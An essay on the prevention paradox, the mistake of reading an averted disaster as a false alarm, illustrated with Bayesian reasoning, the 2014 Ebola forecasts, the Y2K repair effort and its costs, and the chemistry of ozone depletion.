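# The prevention paradox and warnings about emerging threats, from Y2K to AI and biological weapons

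## How a prevented disaster comes to look like a false alarm

The prevention paradox is the mistake of treating a harm that precautions averted as proof that the threat was exaggerated. Experts warn of a danger, people spend money or change their habits to avoid it, the harm does not occur, and critics conclude that the effort was wasted. Some writers call this the preparedness paradox. Such disputes followed the repair of the world's computers before the year 2000, the treaty to protect the ozone layer and the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic. There are now similar disputes about the safeguards that AI companies put on their models to stop people from using them to make biological weapons. The critics are sometimes right that the disaster was never going to happen, but it is hard to tell afterwards because a prevented disaster and a false alarm look much the same.

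The phrase "prevention paradox" became common during the Covid-19 pandemic. In April 2020 the German virologist Christian Drosten applied it to people who saw that Germany's hospitals had not filled up and asked why the shops had to close. He said they were looking only at Germany, and not at New York or Spain.

Epidemiologists had been using the same phrase for something else since the 1980s. In 1981 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that most cases of a disease can arise among people at low risk, because there are so many of them. Suppose that in a city of 100,000, 5,000 people each have a 10% chance of falling ill and the other 95,000 each have a 1% chance. The first group will produce about 500 cases and the second about 950, so treating only the high-risk group would miss roughly two thirds of the cases. A measure that halves the risk for the larger group would prevent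 about 475 cases but lower each person's risk by only half a percentage point. Such a measure does the population much good but, in Rose's words as quoted in *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine*, "offers little to each participating individual". In *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high-risk screening program?*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues found the same pattern in dementia. Over 29 years of follow-up, most people at high risk did not develop the disease, and the results imply that most future cases will come from people at normal risk.

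Rose's paradox concerns how risk is spread across a population, while the newer one concerns how people judge a threat once it has passed. Some writers prefer to call the newer one a self-defeating prophecy and keep the term "prevention paradox" for Rose's. In both cases, nobody can name the people whom the measure saved.

### Warnings that undo themselves

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published an article on the unanticipated consequences of deliberate action. The last cause he discussed was the self-defeating prediction, in which someone publicly predicts a social development and it fails to happen because people change their behavior in response. Econlib, an online economics library, gives the example of twentieth-century warnings that population growth would end in mass starvation. The warnings helped to spur the farm research that made mass starvation unlikely. Merton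 later coined the more famous term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for the reverse case.

A warning defeats itself only if it prompts action and that action prevents the harm. Either condition can fail. Plant breeders might have raised yields for profit even if no one had predicted famine, in which case the forecasters understood the danger but deserve no credit for preventing it. Or the action may have had no effect, and the harm didn't occur for some other reason.

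The pattern is much older than sociology. In the Bible, the prophet Jonah runs away rather than announce the destruction of Nineveh, because he suspects that the people will repent and God will spare them. When he finally delivers the message, that is what happens, and Jonah is furious.

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, that this pattern is unfair to those who give warnings. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote, and it would be "the height of injustice" to mock the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly. "Technology, Philosophy, and Faith", a review in the *Claremont Review of Books*, quotes the passage.

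Jonas was surely right that it is unjust to mock alarmists whose warnings worked. But he assumed that there was a disaster to avert, which the mockers deny. He also recommended a "heuristics of fear", a deliberate effort to picture the remote consequences of a new technology vividly enough to feel afraid of them. People who take that advice will presumably warn of some disasters that would never have happened, and his argument against mockery would apply equally to them.

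### Four combinations

In this section, a threat is real if it would have done serious harm without precautions. Whether the threat was real and whether people took precautions are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations.

| | With precaution | Without precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Real threat | Usually quiet (an averted disaster) | Usually a disaster |
| Unreal threat | Quiet (a false alarm that people paid for) | Quiet (a false alarm that people ignored) |

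A threat may be real or not, and people may or may not take precautions against it. Of the four combinations, only a real threat without precautions ends in disaster. People normally know whether they took precautions, but they want to know whether the threat was real. If they took none, a quiet outcome is strong evidence that it wasn't, because a real threat would probably have hurt them. If they took good precautions, the outcome would have been quiet either way, so it doesn't show whether the threat was real. The prevention paradox is the mistake of interpreting a quiet outcome after precautions as though no one had taken any.

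In practice, threats vary in severity, precautions protect some people and miss others, and luck can prevent a real threat from causing harm. A precaution that only partly works can leave enough damage to convince people that the danger was real, so its organisers can get more credit than if it had worked completely.

### How much a quiet outcome proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, allows some numbers here. Suppose an observer starts out 50% sure that a threat is real. Without precaution, a real threat does visible damage 90% of the time; with precaution, 5% of the time. An unreal threat never does any damage. People take the precaution, and nothing happens. A real threat had a 95% chance of passing quietly and an unreal one was certain to, so the probability that the threat was real is now

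(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.475 / 0.975 ≈ 49%.

The observer has learned almost nothing. Had people taken no precaution, a real threat would have had only a 10% chance of passing quietly, and the same sum would give

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%.

The first result does not depend much on the observer's initial belief. Someone who was 90% sure of the threat should still be just under 90% sure after precautions were taken and no disaster followed, and someone who gave it 10% should now give it about 9.5%. Two people who disagreed beforehand should therefore still disagree by about as much, and their continued disagreement is not a sign of stubbornness.

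All this assumes that the precaution worked. If it was useless, a real threat would still have done damage 90% of the time, and the quiet outcome should lower belief in the threat to 9%, as if people had done nothing. If the precaution halved the chance of damage, from 90% to 45%, belief should fall to about 35%. People who disagree about whether the threat was real therefore end up arguing about how well the precaution worked, which is often uncertain too.

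If an observer initially gives the threat a 50% chance of being real and thinks the precaution is equally likely to be the good one or the useless one, then after a quiet outcome they should put about 31% on an averted disaster, 3% on a real threat that did no harm by luck, and 66% on a false alarm. A critic who sincerely doubts the precaution can therefore move a fair distance towards "false alarm" without committing any fallacy, but it is a mistake to move that far while granting that the precaution worked.

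Defenders of precaution can also make an error, by treating the absence of a disaster as proof that the precaution worked. In an old joke, a man on a train throws scraps of paper out of the window to keep elephants away. When another passenger objects that there are no elephants for miles, he takes this as proof that his method works. People can defend any precaution this way if the threat doesn't appear, however much the precaution cost. Even when the threat was real and the precaution stopped it, the absence of a disaster doesn't show that all the spending was necessary, since half as much might have been enough. Nor does it show that the precaution was worthwhile, which also depends on its cost relative to the loss it would avert, the comparison behind the cost-loss rule. And if people count the absence of a disaster as success and a disaster as vindication, no outcome can count as evidence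 against their claim.

### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Some of the confusion comes from how people remember forecasts. In many warnings, experts estimate the harm to expect if people do not take a stated action, but the estimate is easier to remember than the condition.

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa is a well-documented example. In September 2014, reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone were doubling about every 20 days. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a spreadsheet model to project the epidemic's course in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. With no further intervention and no change in how people behaved, the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. If instead about 70% of patients were in treatment units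 or in community settings with a lower risk of transmission by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. Every month of delay in scaling up would roughly triple the number of daily cases at the peak. The forecasters wrote that the higher figures would become very unlikely as governments carried out the measures they had just announced, and the CDC called the estimates "a warning and a call to action" in its *Questions and Answers* (2014).

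Help did arrive on a large scale. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) puts the final toll at 28,610 reported infections and 11,308 deaths. In November 2014, well before the epidemic ended, Declan Butler wrote in *Nature* that data from the ground contradicted the published models. Rivers and many co-authors replied in the same journal, in *Ebola* (2014), that case counts below the modelled baseline had been an early sign that the response was having an effect. The Santa Fe Institute, where one of the co-authors worked, announced the reply under the heading *Op-ed: Outbreak forecasts sometimes wrong because they work* (2014). Martin Meltzer, who led the CDC work, said in Popular Science's *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists Predicted*, "We knew, or we very much hoped that we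 would be wrong."

A conditional forecast can be checked only for the scenario whose condition came true, which here was the one with action. Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*, compared the 10,000 to 27,000 cases that the model had projected for Liberia by 21 January 2015, given urgent action, with the 8,500 to 24,000 that occurred. CDC was assessing its own forecast (Thomas Frieden was the agency's director, and Inger Damon had co-written the forecast), but the match is close.

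I find the other branch harder to accept at face value.

Chowell and colleagues report that most models overestimated the size of the epidemic. District-level data, which became public only in November 2014, showed local outbreaks levelling off after a few rounds of transmission. In Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic most likely began, growth was slower than exponential before any large intervention had started. Chowell and colleagues attribute this to people changing their behaviour as they became aware of the disease, and to infections clustering among close contacts, so that infected people often met others who had already caught the virus.

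Meltzer and colleagues had assumed "no change in behaviour", so their forecast was not refuted when villagers began to keep away from the sick. But clustering is part of how the disease spreads, and it would have held the total down even if nobody had done anything. The forecasters had also cautioned that projections of around three months might be more appropriate, and 20 January was nearly five months after their last data. The figure of 550,000 was therefore probably too high, though nobody can say with confidence by how much, and the danger was still real. Chowell and colleagues think it likely that the dire early estimates set off the international response.

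### Evidence that can separate the two readings

The fact that a predicted disaster didn't happen is, by itself, little evidence of whether it was averted or the warning was a false alarm. Four other kinds of evidence can help tell the two apart, and the Ebola epidemic provides some of each.

An unprotected comparison is a similar country, firm or system that took little precaution. In July 2014 a traveller from Liberia brought Ebola to Nigeria. Frieden and Damon recount that health workers there traced more than 800 contacts and made 19,000 home visits to check on them, and that the outbreak stopped after 19 further cases in two cities. Somebody who looked only at Nigeria might have thought the alarm excessive, but Liberia, where the response had lagged for months, was evidence of what the same virus could do. Drosten's appeal to New York and Spain was the same type of argument. Such comparisons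 are rarely exact. Nigeria had a single imported case and could borrow experienced staff from its polio programme. If everybody takes the precaution, there may be no unprotected case to compare.

Researchers can use a model to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the precaution. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* fitted the CDC model to Liberia's case counts for 2014. In the fitted version, 20% of patients were in treatment units, 35% were in community care or similar settings, and 45% were at home without effective isolation. The modellers then moved the 20% into the group at home and ran the model again. The difference in cases between the two runs is an estimate of how many the treatment units prevented. Specialists in natural hazards have adopted the same approach, because success in their field means that "nothing happens".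 That phrase comes from *Shedding light on avoided disasters*, which proposes calculating "probabilistic lives saved". *Learning From Success, Not Catastrophe* (2022) also uses counterfactual analysis to draw attention to successful risk reduction. The estimates depend on the accuracy of the model, and a model that overstates how fast a disease spreads will also overstate how many cases the treatment units prevented.

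Measuring the hazard directly avoids some of this problem, because the result does not depend on what happened after the precaution. Scientists could measure the thinning of the ozone layer, and an engineer in 1998 could set a computer's clock forward and see whether a program failed. The doubling time of Ebola cases in August 2014 was a similar measurement, since it came before most of the outside help. Such measurements usually do not establish how large the eventual disaster would be. If a program crashes on a test machine, the engineer has found a real fault but cannot tell from the crash whether a city would have lost its electricity.

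The last kind of evidence is a record of faults or attempts that were caught. In December 1994 hijackers seized an Air France airliner at Algiers, apparently intending to bring it down on Paris, and French commandos stormed the plane at Marseille. The plot had a fair chance of succeeding and was good evidence of a real threat, but airlines did not change their rules to keep hijackers out of the cockpit until after the attacks of September 2001.

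Such records can also be evidence against a precaution. From October 2014, US health departments monitored more than 20,000 travellers from the three countries worst affected by Ebola, checking for fever and other symptoms for 21 days. By mid-May 2015 they had referred 28 people for medical evaluation, none of whom had Ebola. Screening at departure airports may have kept sick people off the planes, and the monitoring would have been valuable if it had found a case. But the lack of cases is some evidence that the monitoring averted little, even though the epidemic was real.

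## The year 2000 computer problem

In the late 1990s, companies and governments repaired computer systems that could not handle dates after 1999. Newspapers carried warnings of power cuts, vanished bank balances and aircraft failing in flight. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the "millennium bug", or Y2K, had been a myth or a swindle.

Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who led Deloitte's Y2K services internationally in the 1990s, argues in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that people drew the wrong lesson from Y2K. John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had published sceptical articles before 2000, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent specifically on the date problem was wasted. Both men are defending positions they took at the time, but they agree on more than one might expect, including that the fault existed.

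### The fault and its repair

Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so 1995 became 95. The practice began with punched cards, which held only 80 characters, and continued because storage was expensive and programmers did not expect their work to last until 2000.

Such a program calculates elapsed time by subtracting one two-digit year from another. In 1999, a loan made in 1995 was 99 − 95 = 4 years old. A year later, the same program would calculate 00 − 95 = −95 instead of 5. Depending on the program, it might then stop, charge negative interest, or drop the minus sign and treat the loan as 95 years old. The payroll software at Berlin's German Opera treated a child born in 1995 as a 95-year-old and refused the parents a family subsidy. Comparisons between dates also went wrong. In 1997, a credit card due to expire in 2000 looked as if it had expired long ago, because 00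 is smaller than 97.

In a related fault, the clocks in many personal computers jumped back to 1980 when the century changed. Some programs did not treat 2000 as a leap year, because their programmers knew that century years usually aren't leap years but forgot the exception for years divisible by 400. Embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, pipelines and factory machines, also used dates, and they were hard to find and often impossible to reprogram. Engineers feared that, unlike earlier software errors, these could make many unrelated systems fail on the same day.

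The most thorough repair was date expansion, in which programmers converted both the programs and the stored data to four-digit years. It was expensive because every system that exchanged dates with the repaired one had to change too. Windowing was cheaper. Programmers left the data alone and added a rule, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. With this rule, the program would read the loan's dates as 1995 and 2000 and get 5. But connected systems had to use the same cut-off, and the program would read 2020 as 1920.

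Many firms replaced their old systems altogether. Thomas says consultants liked to recommend this because it earned them more. Customers then asked for extra features, the projects ran late, and some of the new systems went into service with too little testing.

Estimates of the worldwide cost usually run from $300 billion to $500 billion, though the evidence supports little more precise than "hundreds of billions of dollars". Thomas repeats the range but admits that it "is not well evidenced". *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, takes its $500 billion figure from a Newsweek journalist. It also cites $320 billion from the market research firm IDC, which put the American share at $134 billion. The US Commerce Department estimated American spending at about $100 billion, and the consultancy Gartner estimated it at $150 billion to $225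 billion. Cabanis-Brewin (1999), in *Y2K*, reported a forecast by the consultancy Cap Gemini of nearly $900 billion worldwide. Many organisations based their estimates on their lines of code multiplied by a rough price per line. It is also unclear how much spending to count, since some of it went on new computers that firms would have bought a year or two later anyway.

### What the tests found

In mid-1997 the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks at its Sterling Heights assembly plant forward to the end of 1999. The security system shut down and nobody could enter or leave. The time clocks also stopped working, so the company could not have paid its staff. A Swedish nuclear utility ran the same test in 1998, expecting no problems, but its computers did not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. The Swedish story is weaker evidence because Thomas took it from a website that collected Y2K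 reports. A reactor is also supposed to shut down when its computers malfunction.

The food company Kraft tested 832 of the programmable controllers that run its production lines. Only 83 used dates, and about 4% of those, or roughly three controllers, would have gone wrong in 2000. That is fewer than one in 200 of the controllers tested, but Kraft could not have known which three without checking. It regarded all of them as critical, because a line that might be undercooking food has to stop.

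The fault was much more common in systems that processed records. Visa found that about one in ten card terminals could not accept cards expiring in 2000, and it asked banks to stop issuing them for a while. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reported that the Ministry of Defence had identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical, and that 35% needed fixing and 18% needed major work. The ministry also found that the Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired.

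However quiet the new year turned out to be, the fault was real, and in business and government records it was widespread.

### What failed anyway

Some systems failed despite the repairs. About 900 families in a South Korean town lost their heating. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. A botched Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, recounts that of the failures discussed at a conference of Y2K managers in late January 2000, 80% were insignificant, 16% caused brief interruptions and 4% caused significant ones.

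Stuart Umpleby, a systems scientist at George Washington University, also heard that many organisations had switched off equipment for the night and that, by one report, electricity demand was a third of normal. Some power equipment broke down, but other plants had ample spare capacity. The count of failures is also certainly too low. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

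The most serious known failure took place in a laboratory at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield. In *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, Chozos reconstructed it from the official inquiry. The laboratory used a program written in 1988 to estimate each pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The program combined blood test results with the mother's age at delivery, and from 1 January 2000 it got the age wrong. Over nearly five months it put 158 high-risk women in the low-risk group, so doctors did not offer them the follow-up test.

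A nurse at another hospital noticed within two weeks that too few high-risk results were coming back. She called the laboratory after seeing a low-risk result for a woman whose age alone should have put her in the high-risk group. A staff member there asked the colleague who had run the Y2K tests, who said they had gone well. Nobody logged the call. In the spring a midwife at a third hospital began raising the same concern. The laboratory found the problem only in May, after someone corrected a mistyped date of birth and saw that the risk estimate did not change. Once the program's author looked at the code, he found and fixed the bug within 37 minutes.

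According to Chozos, two of the women gave birth to children with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports four births and two abortions.

Defenders of Y2K work sometimes cite the Sheffield case, and it does show that an unrepaired date fault could hurt people. But the laboratory had taken the precaution of testing the program, and the successful test made the staff slower to believe the nurse.

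### The worst forecasts

The gloomiest predictions depended on two beliefs about technology. One was that faulty chips were hidden in machinery everywhere. In February 1998 the British government's awareness campaign said that about 5% of embedded systems failed Y2K tests, and that 50% to 80% of more sophisticated ones did. In late 1998 and early 1999, American projections were that 2% to 3% of embedded chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, the Senate committee reports, analysis of test results had lowered the prediction to 0.001%, two to three thousand times less. Kraft's rate was hundreds of times higher than that, probably because industrial controllers are more likely to keep dates than the average chip, but it was still far below the early figures.

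The other belief was that a fault at a supplier or a power station would set off further failures and spread through the economy. Thomas, who had taken the danger seriously, concedes that systems turned out to be less tightly connected than people had feared. He also says that people exaggerated the threat to some extent, some because they had equipment to sell or headlines to write, and others because they thought nothing else would get managers to act.

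Many of the warnings were conditional forecasts. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, said in January 2000 that if nobody had done anything more after about 1998, "the world as we knew it would end". That was probably not true, because it depended on both the hidden chips and the chain of failures, and there is good evidence against each. A more modest forecast, that unrepaired payroll, billing and tax systems would produce large-scale errors for months, fits what the tests found.

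The people doing the work were sincerely worried. At the January 2000 conference, an annoyed audience member asked Joe Weiss, of the Electric Power Research Institute, why the industry hadn't told people that the grid would be fine. Weiss replied, "We did not know that it would work." They had been fairly confident, but they might have missed something.

### The case for waiting

Quiggin's alternative was to fix on failure, repairing faults as they appear instead of searching for them beforehand. Organisations already deal with most software bugs this way. He made an exception for a few "mission-critical systems requiring continuous real-time availability", such as aircraft navigation. For everything else, he argued, people were used to computers making mistakes and had ways of coping.

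He also thought that the evidence for this policy was available before 2000. Some Y2K failures should have come early, because many programs look ahead and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000 (65 divided by 35 is 1.9). No critical system had been reported as failing during 1999, so the same ratio implied no critical failures in 2000.

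The arithmetic is slightly too simple, because a year without failures does not prove that the expected number was zero. Had it been three, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none. A cautious analyst could therefore have allowed for up to about three critical failures in 1999 and, on Gartner's ratio, five or six in 2000, still far short of the collapse that some people were predicting. In recollections that Columbia Engineering gathered twenty years later, Thomas said he had been "pretty confident that all would be well" because failures had not been growing as the date approached, though he still filled his baths with water.

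One weakness in the argument is that a quiet 1999 was poor evidence about embedded systems. Programs that look ahead can fail early, but a machine that only reads the current date could not fail until 2000 arrived. Quiggin argued separately that sensible designers would have avoided making such machines depend on the right date, because they would then break whenever someone changed the battery. The low failure rate for chips suggests that he was right.

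The other weakness is timing. Quiggin says the evidence became decisive by mid-1999, but most companies had aimed to finish their repairs by the end of 1998. IDC's figures imply that about a quarter of American spending came in 1999 ($34 billion of $134 billion), and some of that was spent before the summer. The scarcity of failures in 1999 was a good reason to stop spending late in the year, but companies deciding in 1997 whether to begin repairs did not have that evidence.

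For that earlier decision, Quiggin relies on experience with older date errors. He says that programs had been mishandling leap years for decades, and that the lack of publicity suggested the results were too minor to report. At least one error was expensive. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the control software at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366, got a zero it could not handle, and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the shutdown in time to switch to manual control, which saved millions of dollars.

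The Sheffield case is a bigger problem for fix on failure. The repair took 37 minutes, as Quiggin would have expected, but it took almost five months for anyone with access to the code to accept that there was a failure. By then some of the harm could not be undone. The policy works when a failure is obvious and the repair can wait, as with a jammed ticket machine, but it works badly when a program keeps producing plausible wrong answers. Quiggin's exception would not have helped, because screening blood samples does not require continuous real-time availability. The exception should cover any system whose errors could do serious harm before people notice them.

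### Italy and the small firms

Quiggin's best-known argument compares Italy, widely considered the least prepared of the rich countries, with the others. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the body's head estimated that only 20% of Italians thought the problem was serious. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a private British body that campaigned on the issue, advised travellers to keep away from Italy and Germany for five weeks. Italy had no serious trouble when the date changed. Quiggin argues that if a country with computers everywhere could do so little and come to no harm, the others had wasted their money.

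Italy did some work on the problem, though less than the United States. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, which the United Nations set up with World Bank money, divided IDC's spending estimates for 1999 by each country's number of telephone lines, which it used as a rough measure of how much digital equipment the country had.

| | Y2K spending in 1999 | Telephone lines (1997) | Spending per line |
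|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

By these figures, Italy spent half as much per line as the United States, so it was hardly an unprotected country to compare against. But the figures cover only 1999, when Italy was hurrying and American companies had already done most of their work. IDC's total for the United States comes to almost $780 per line. If Italy spent little before 1999, the real gap was much wider than two to one, and Quiggin's comparison is better than the table makes it look.

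The work done in Italy matters as well as the amount spent. Umpleby reports that when the government's coordinator finally began to call the key utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had been working with the utilities for some time, because their Italian operations depended on those services, and apparently no one had told the government. American embassies heard similar reports from multinationals in other countries, and by November 1999 the US government had decided not to evacuate its citizens from the countries it had been worried about. The Senate committee gave much the same explanation for why there were so few problems abroad, and added that many countries had operated equipment by hand over the new year or simply set their computers' clocks back.

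Those who started late also paid less. In 1996 repairs to large business programs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead it fell to a few cents, because software firms developed tools that found and corrected the dates automatically. The early starters had also published lists of vulnerable devices, so latecomers could focus on only those. The Conversation published the stronger claim that manufacturers' corrections had protected even people who made no preparations.

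Koskinen said in an interview with the US government's Office of International Information Programs (2000) that developing countries escaped partly because they relied less on digital technology. Quiggin accepts this explanation for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that the countries with the oldest computers should have suffered most, since the fault was supposed to be worst in code from the 1970s and 1980s. He also argues that the idea that countries learned from others conflicts with the official account, in which somebody had to check vast numbers of individual devices. If Italy could save money by waiting for others to do the work, he asks, why didn't Australia do the same?

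The point about old computers is good, and nobody seems to have answered it. The point about checking devices is partly right. Copies of the same device running the same software contain the same fault, so one laboratory's test can serve thousands of owners. That makes cheap late repairs believable, but it also means much of the early checking was duplication. The question about Australia is more persuasive in hindsight than it would have been at the time. In 1996, a government that chose to wait would have been betting that prices would fall when the experts expected them to rise, and it could not move the deadline. Not every country could have waited, because somebody had to pay for the tools.

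Small firms are a better test of fix on failure than Italy, because multinationals would not have repaired their systems for them. The British government calculated that 86% of small and medium-sized firms were ready. Its target group was about 250,000 companies with 10 to 249 employees, so some 35,000 of them may not have been ready, yet the country had no significant disruption. In the United States, the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion suggested that small firms had fixed their problems quickly without telling anyone. Quiggin points out that this describes fix on failure working. Many of these firms had some protection because they used standard software that its makers had already corrected. But for an ordinary small business with no dangerous equipment, waiting seems to have been the right policy.

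### Was it worth the money?

Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would avert. According to the British government, the Inland Revenue spent £30 million on Y2K work for its tax collection systems, and a failure could have cost up to ten times that. At £300 million, the repairs were worthwhile if the chance of failure without them was above 30/300, or 10%. If the loss would have been only £100 million, the threshold would be 30%. The government had an interest in looking prudent, but the chance that an unrepaired tax system full of two-digit years would have failed badly was surely above both thresholds.

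A lot of other work was also unjustified under the same rule. Quiggin sat on the board of a government body that mostly produced reports and had no systems that depended critically on dates. It still received official advice to check even its microwave ovens for compliance. Spending any money on this check was not worthwhile, because an oven that shows the wrong year does no damage.

It is harder to say how much of the total was necessary and how much was wasted. Soon after 1 January 2000, IDC estimated that the hype had cost $70 billion worldwide, including contingency planning and unnecessary repairs, as Barton reported in *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers* in the New Zealand Herald. That is a little over a fifth of the $320 billion IDC gave as the total. If the estimate is roughly right, the waste was enormous, but most of the spending was still justified. Quiggin would put the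 wasted share much higher.

Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, answered that complaining afterwards was like saying, "I wasted my fire premium because my house didn't burn down". He was right that people should judge insurance by what they knew when they bought it. The Senate committee judged the spending this way, using the testimony and research available in 1998 and early 1999, and concluded that it was necessary. But people who buy fire insurance can look up how often houses burn down and compare premiums. Y2K managers had no comparable record to consult, and the figures they had for embedded chips were wildly wrong. Their decisions could have been reasonable even if much of the money was wasted.

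In the best-known statistical study, *Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology*, Anderson, Banker and Ravindran (2006) compared Y2K spending with the stock market value of Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in the United States. They found that, on average, companies that spent more were worth more, particularly in industries where information technology was changing how firms did business. They suggest that managers used the deadline to buy modern systems that could connect them with customers and suppliers.

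This is some evidence that the companies did not waste their money. It is not evidence that the date fault was dangerous, because the reported gains came from better computers and would have been just as large if the old ones had handled 2000 perfectly. Good management may also explain why some companies both spent more on technology and were worth more.

Repairing the main record-keeping systems of governments, banks and large companies and checking equipment that could injure people were very probably worth it, but the drive to certify everything else probably was not.

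### Why nobody wanted to be the sceptic

Quiggin thinks consultants took advantage of an existing fear rather than tricking the world into overspending. He attributes the overspending to the unequal blame that people inside organisations faced. A manager who argued for fix on failure would get little credit if it saved money, and might lose their job if something broke, even if Y2K had nothing to do with it. A manager who argued for checking everything was safe either way. If nothing happened, people would take that as proof that the checking had worked.

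The law made this worse, especially in the United States. Jurors had little sympathy for companies that knowingly ignored a small risk, and any juror could understand this one. By 1997 most audit firms had also told their clients that they would need proof that critical systems would survive the date before they could approve the accounts. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock, so that they could sell upgrades.

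Quiggin argues that only English-speaking countries panicked, and he attributes this to the threat of lawsuits, since their legal systems rely more on such suits. This part of his account is doubtful because, according to the Senate committee, some analysts believed that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States.

His general point about blame is more convincing. Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?* described a few executives questioning the cost, but said that computer managers were mainly receiving praise. Quiggin knew of no lawsuits over excessive spending. Sceptics risked taking the blame personally if they were wrong, while everyone would have shared the savings if they were right, so staff probably voiced fewer doubts than they had. Quiggin suggests appointing somebody to argue the other side, as the Catholic Church used to do when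 considering candidates for sainthood.

Unequal blame still mattered after 1 January 2000, because hardly anyone had a reason to find out whether the money had been well spent. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and published a 17-page report that did not try to weigh costs against benefits. The final report of the US President's Council was about 30 pages long. The British government's report was longer and listed about 80 lessons and benefits, but it was not a cost-benefit study either.

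Auditors could have properly evaluated the repairs by taking a sample of repaired programs, running the old versions with the clock set to 2000, and working out what the failures would have cost. This would have given a direct estimate of the losses the repairs prevented, and it would have been cheap compared with the repairs. It became impossible as the old systems went out of use. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the date, Quiggin observed that "no one much has changed their mind".

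## The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms, found mostly in the stratosphere, 15 to 30 kilometres up. It absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more sunburn, skin cancer and crop damage. In 1974 two chemists warned that a family of industrial gases would destroy much of the ozone. Governments restricted the gases, first separately and then through a 1987 treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Most of the ozone is still there.

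The evidence about the hazard is much better for ozone depletion than for Y2K, where nobody kept the old programs running to see what they would have done. Scientists have watched the ozone layer for decades. The treaty came too late to prevent all the damage, so they can still measure the hazard in the hole that opens over Antarctica every spring.

### How the gases destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. From the 1930s, manufacturers used them in refrigerators, and later in aerosol cans, foams and solvents, because they do not burn, are not very poisonous and react with almost nothing. In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock found one of them, CFC-11, in the air over the remote Atlantic. The amounts suggested that nearly all the CFC-11 ever made was still in the atmosphere.

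Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where it would go. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the air, and the sunlight near the ground lacks the wavelengths that break them apart. Over some years they drift up into the stratosphere, where stronger ultraviolet light knocks off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

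A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, transfers it to a free oxygen atom, and is left unchanged. It can repeat this many thousands of times before it ends up in a more stable compound, so a few parts per billion of chlorine can seriously damage the ozone layer. Molina and Rowland published the mechanism in *Nature* in June 1974. They soon estimated that if emissions continued at the rate of the early 1970s, the world would eventually lose 7% to 13% of its ozone.

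This cycle works best at an altitude of about 40 kilometres. It is slow lower down, where most of the ozone is, because free oxygen atoms are scarce there and most of the chlorine is bound in hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which do not destroy ozone. Molina and Rowland therefore expected gradual thinning around the world and did not predict a hole.

The hole needs extreme cold. In the Antarctic winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, cuts off the air over the continent. The temperature inside falls below about −78 °C, and thin clouds form in the stratosphere. On the surface of the cloud particles, the two harmless compounds react with each other:

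HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

Chlorine gas (Cl₂) builds up in the dark. When the sun returns in late winter, sunlight splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone and form chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide becomes so concentrated that its molecules react with each other, and sunlight breaks up the product, releasing chlorine to destroy more ozone. This cycle doesn't require free oxygen atoms. Within about six weeks, it can destroy nearly all the ozone at altitudes of roughly 14 to 20 kilometres. In late spring, the polar vortex breaks up and ozone flows in from outside.

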